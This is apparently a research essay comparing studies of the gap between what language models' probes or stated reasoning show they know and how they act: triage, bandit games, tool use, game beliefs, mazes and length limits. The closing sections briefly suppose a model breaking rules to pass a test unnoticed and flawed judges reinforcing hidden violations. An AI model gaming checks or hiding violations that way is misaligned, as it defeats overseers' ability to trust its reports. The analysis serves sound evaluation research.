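| Schmied and colleagues | Whether the model's written calculation favours the right button | Whether the model presses it | Yes, share of decisions |
| Basu and colleagues | How well a probe ranks hazardous cases above benign ones | Share of hazardous cases that the answers flag | No |
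| Sobotka and colleagues | Payoff from the best reply to a belief read by a probe | Payoff from the model's own play | Yes, points in the game |
| Okcu and colleagues | Value of the best move, given a probe's reading of the maze | Value of the model's move | Only roughly, because the values are estimates |
| Li and colleagues | Tools that the model lists as necessary | Tools that it calls | Yes, overlap with the correct set |

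The LARFT study did not measure how well a model counts and how well it writes to a limit on the same scale, although this is easy to do for length. Researchers could compare the model's average error in words when it counts a text with its average error when it writes to a limit.

### Subtracting a detection rate from a ranking score

Basu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient cases and asked it to identify the ones that needed urgent attention. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign. The model flagged 65 of the hazardous cases, or 45.1%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers subtract the first percentage from the second and report a 53-point gap between internal knowledge and output.

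AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random hazardous case above a random benign one, so guessing would give 50%. It measures only the ranking, while a detection rate also depends on the threshold at which the model recommends urgent care. Suppose a model ranked all 400 cases perfectly but recommended urgent care only for the top 65. Its AUROC would be 100% and its detection rate 45.1%. Subtracting one from the other would give a gap of 55 points, all of it due to the strict threshold.

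Qwen2.5-7B was not just being strict, since it also flagged 40 benign cases. To compare it with the probe fairly, we need to convert one of the two figures. If scores for hazardous and benign cases follow bell curves of equal width, the conversion gives:

| Scale | Probe | Model's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected while flagging 15.6% of benign cases | about 97% | 45% | 52 points |
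| AUROC | 98% | about 74% | 25 points |

A gap remains on a common scale, but its size depends on which scale we choose. The published figure is close to the one in the first row only by coincidence.

A more serious problem is that the probe may have detected who wrote each case rather than whether it was hazardous. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a physician had written the case would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The study also measured the model's behavior with software that searched its answers for keywords, which could miss urgent advice phrased differently.

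Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by intervening in the model's internal computation. They also used Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through named medical concepts.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
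| Qwen2.5-7B: set 20 hazard-related features to their level in detected cases | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: shift one layer toward detected cases | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: strong steering toward detected cases | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only strong steering corrected more misses than it caused, and it left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. Its net gain of 15 counts only hazardous cases, so it excludes any extra false alarms. At a tenth of that strength, the same direction corrected 5 misses and a random direction corrected 7.

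The paper argues that these results suggest fundamental limits on correcting a model by editing its hidden states. But the steering direction was the average difference between detected and missed hazards, which had a cosine of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazardous from benign cases. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of simply raising the hazard reading. And if the probe was partly detecting who wrote the case, the model may have had less information about hazards to act on than the AUROC suggests.

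### Credit for knowing what to do

The gambling game avoids the problem of scales. A player faces several buttons, each with a fixed but unknown average payoff, and has 50 presses in which to earn as much as possible. Pressing the best button so far is tempting, but an untried one might be better. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, handles this by giving each button the value

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

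where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The player presses the button with the highest value. A button that nobody has pressed has an infinite value, so the player tries every button once before repeating any.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down this rule, calculate the values and act on them. Its calculation favoured the right button in 87% of decisions. But it pressed the right button in only 21%, and in 58% it pressed the button with the highest value among those it had already tried. The 87% is the sum of a row that includes the other two figures, so all three are probably shares of all decisions. Among the decisions with a correct calculation, the model would then have pressed the right button about 24% of the time. (The paper is not quite consistent here. Its introduction gives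 64% for the safe choices and an appendix gives 89% for the correct calculations.)

In one of the paper's examples, the model calculated a value of about 1.17 for the blue button, 1.47 for green and infinity for the rest. It then wrote that green had the highest value, and pressed green. The scoring treats this as a correct calculation followed by a wrong action, but the mistake was in comparing the values, and the action matched the model's conclusion. A comparable failure with length would be to write "300 words so far, and the limit is 200, so there is room for more".

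The example also shows how easily a model can be credited with knowing what to do. As long as any button is untried, the rule favours an untried one, so the model gets the right answer by remembering that untried buttons have infinite value.

After reinforcement learning on the payoffs, the smaller Gemma2 2B and 9B models lost less reward relative to always pressing the best button. The share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward for each untried button raised that share further, from 50% to 70%. The paper concludes that such training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but it measured the 87% and 21% only in the untrained 27B model, so there is no direct before-and-after comparison. As in the LARFT study, behaviour improved when the reward depended on it.

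Imitation worked much better here than it did for length. After supervised fine-tuning on games played by the UCB rule, Gemma2 2B did about as well as the rule, even when the examples showed the button presses without the calculations. This is probably because the decision makes up all of a button press but very little of a long response.

### When reasoning closes the gap

The tool benchmark by Li and colleagues has 1,076 tasks. Some need external tools, for example to fetch live data, some need none, and some are mixed. A model first lists the tools that a task requires, without using them. In a separate run, it does the task with the tools available. The tools it lists and the tools it uses are each compared with the correct list, and the score is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number of different tools in either. The paper then computes the share of tasks with a correct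 judgment and a wrong action, minus the share with a wrong judgment and a correct action.

This excess fell from 42.6 to 2.0 points when a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters reasoned before acting, which looks like strong evidence that reasoning connects knowing to doing. But that result covers only tasks that need tools. The tasks that need none suggest another explanation:

| Tasks and version of the model | Judgment score | Action score | Excess of correct judgments |
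|---|---|---|---|
| Tools needed, no reasoning | 98.7 | 57.3 | +42.6 |
| Tools needed, reasoning | 97.7 | 97.2 | +2.0 |
| No tools needed, no reasoning | 8.0 | 45.5 | −37.2 |
| No tools needed, reasoning | 24.6 | 18.9 | +6.3 |

Without reasoning, the model classified tools as necessary for nearly every task, including 92% of those that needed none. Its near-perfect accuracy on tasks that did need tools may reflect a tendency to list whatever tools are available. Similarly, GLM-4-9B-Chat's word counts could look accurate because it copied them from the request.

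The version that reasons called tools more often, whether or not the task needed them. This helped on tasks that needed a tool, but on tasks that did not, the share in which it called one rose from about 55% to 81%. Much of the improvement on tool-dependent tasks may therefore come from a greater readiness to call tools rather than a closer link between the model's judgment and its actions. A length benchmark with only "at least" limits would have the same problem, since a model could improve its score simply by writing more.

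Reasoning does not always eliminate the gap either. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons, had an excess of 44.5 points on tasks that need tools. In 42% of the tasks that needed no tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning correctly judged that none was necessary and then called one anyway.

### Did the probe miss what governs the action?

A probe may find accurate information in a model while the model acts on something else. Sobotka and colleagues address this objection. In their simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B, and their choices determine the payoffs. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from earlier rounds. A probe estimates this probability from the hidden state just before the model acts. The researchers then compare the expected payoff of the best reply to this estimate with the expected payoff of the model's own play.

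The best reply would have scored higher in about 95% of games, across three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's strategy exactly. But steering the models along the probe's direction moved their choices as intended in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. One possible objection is that the probe found a copy of the information that the model does not act on.

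Sobotka and colleagues answer that the payoff comparison changes nothing inside the model, so it holds whether or not the probe found the representation that drives the choice. The information was present just before the action. Every later component starts with a linear operation that could read it, and the only step left was to compare two expected payoffs. They found the same shortfall using beliefs that the models stated in words, a test that needs no probe. They accept that the choice may depend on a richer representation that includes the probe's direction.

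This reply shows that the model could have played better, but not that it held a belief about its opponent and failed to act on it, because later layers may never have read the information about the opponent. The belief is also close to a simple tally. A linear predictor given only the game's visible history was nearly as accurate as the probe for this variable, though not for more complicated ones such as the opponent's type.

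Many of these games also don't require a belief about the opponent. In the paper's sample prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points depending on the opponent's choice, while A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is always better. If each payoff is an independent random number, then in half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses the worse action in such a game has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent. Computing the best reply to a fixed guess, such as that the opponent plays A half the time, would show how much of the 95% depends on beliefs.

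At least some of the failure came from a habit of favoring the letter A. The model often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. The preference stayed with the letter when the researchers swapped the labels. This resembles length control when a model's stopping habit outweighs its word count. The gap was also smaller in a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, where it largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

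### Changing the text works better than changing the hidden states

Okcu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through a 9-by-9 grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They define the gap as

value of the best move − value of the chosen move,

averaging each value over the states that the probes consider possible. On this measure, the gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before moving. Yet the probes became worse at reading the model's location, with accuracy falling from 35% to 13%. The researchers infer that reasoning made the moves more consistent with the available information without making that information more precise.

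The size of the drop is hard to trust because the researchers had to estimate these values from the model's moves. They did so separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be in the same unit. Before reasoning, the estimated values correctly predicted only 29% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. A simpler observation from the same study is easier to interpret, though it comes from only three hand-picked cases. The model tried to move in a direction blocked by a wall, even though it correctly reported when asked that the wall was there.

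The most useful result for the length question is that a written assertion changed the model's move more often than edits to its hidden states did. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning with a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where its original choice had a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. Steering the hidden states toward a chosen move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size. Completely replacing the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens redirected the move in 20.8% of cases.

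Okcu and colleagues add that the failed edits show only that these particular edits don't control the model's moves, and that the model may still use the information. The rest of the reasoning was still in the model's context and presumably still supported the original move.

In length control, too, models follow a true word count much better when it appears in their text than when a probe can only read something similar from their hidden states. But written information is not always enough. When Sobotka and colleagues put the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models' choices changed a good deal but their payoffs did not consistently improve. Unlike a word count, which a model can compare directly with a limit, a belief about an opponent is useful only after a further calculation.

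### Can a probe predict obedience?

Unlike these five studies, *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml et al., 2024) directly examines whether a model will follow an instruction. The researchers trained probes to predict this from the hidden states before the model had written anything. The probes had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88 for familiar types of instruction attached to new tasks, but did little better than chance for new types of instruction.

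So the hidden states contained some information about whether the model would follow each type of instruction, but apparently no general signal of instruction-following. The five main types did not include a length limit, and a probe trained on them would probably not predict which responses will exceed one. Steering along the probe's direction raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points. The direction corresponded to how the prompt was phrased, which fits the finding that small changes in wording affect how often models hit an exact word count.

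A model might contain an accurate forecast that it will break a rule and still be unable to identify the violation afterward. A companion paper, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), found that models were poor at estimating whether they had followed an instruction, particularly when the errors were subtle. Estimates from hidden states were somewhat better but still inadequate in the more complex cases. For some rules, then, the first problem may be that models don't recognise their own violations.

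### What length offers, and what it lacks

A program can count words exactly and at almost no cost, whereas triage needs physicians to label each case. In the maze study, researchers had to infer the model's goal from its actions, but with a word limit the user states the target. Length errors vary in size, so partial improvement is visible. Researchers can also vary the requested length to detect a model that gives the same answer every time, which is harder when every task in a set needs tools.

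Keeping to a length limit is harder than acting in the other tasks, though. Pressing a button or moving one square is a single choice, while the length of a response depends on hundreds of choices about content. Some of the length gap may therefore come from poor planning, which matters less in the other tasks.

Length control differs from other tasks mainly in having low stakes. A summary of 220 words instead of 200 seldom harms anyone, and a model may have learned from people's preferences that a limit is approximate. Missing an emergency can cause serious harm, and it would be odd to excuse that as a loose reading of the instruction. Length control also involves only a mild conflict between covering everything and being brief. A model gains nothing by hiding that it exceeded an ordinary word limit, whereas a model that breaks a rule to pass a test might score better if nobody notices.

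### From counting words to following rules

A developer who wants a model to stop revealing personal information might train it to identify messages that do. The length experiment is a reason not to assume that the model will then reveal less. Like counting practice, this training would reward only correct answers, whatever the model writes in its own messages. The argument isn't specific to counting words, so it probably applies to a fairly wide range of tasks.

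The evidence doesn't show how large the gap will be in other tasks. It comes from four small models, whose counting may not have improved much. Some rules may also be easier to act on than a length limit. A model about to write someone's home address could in principle recognise the violation at that token, without tracking anything across the whole response. Training to recognise violations might then carry over to behaviour much better than training to count did.

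Rewarding compliance works for length limits, and prior practice at recognition may help, but these findings are harder to extend to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues could reward compliance because a program measured it perfectly. For a rule about privacy or honesty, the reward usually has to come from a person or another model, who will miss some violations. Training would then reinforce those violations, and the judge's score would overstate the improvement. Before relying on such training, developers would need to check the model's behaviour with a more accurate measure than the judge.

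Length results are more useful for understanding why models fail than for estimating how often they fail. They show that a model can break a plain instruction, and sometimes describe the violation correctly, with nothing obvious to gain. So breaking a rule it can recognise is, on its own, weak evidence that a model has a hidden motive. Perfect adherence to word limits is also a poor guide to whether a model will follow a rule when it would gain from breaking it, because it shows only that the model can connect a measurement to its behaviour when it has little reason not to.
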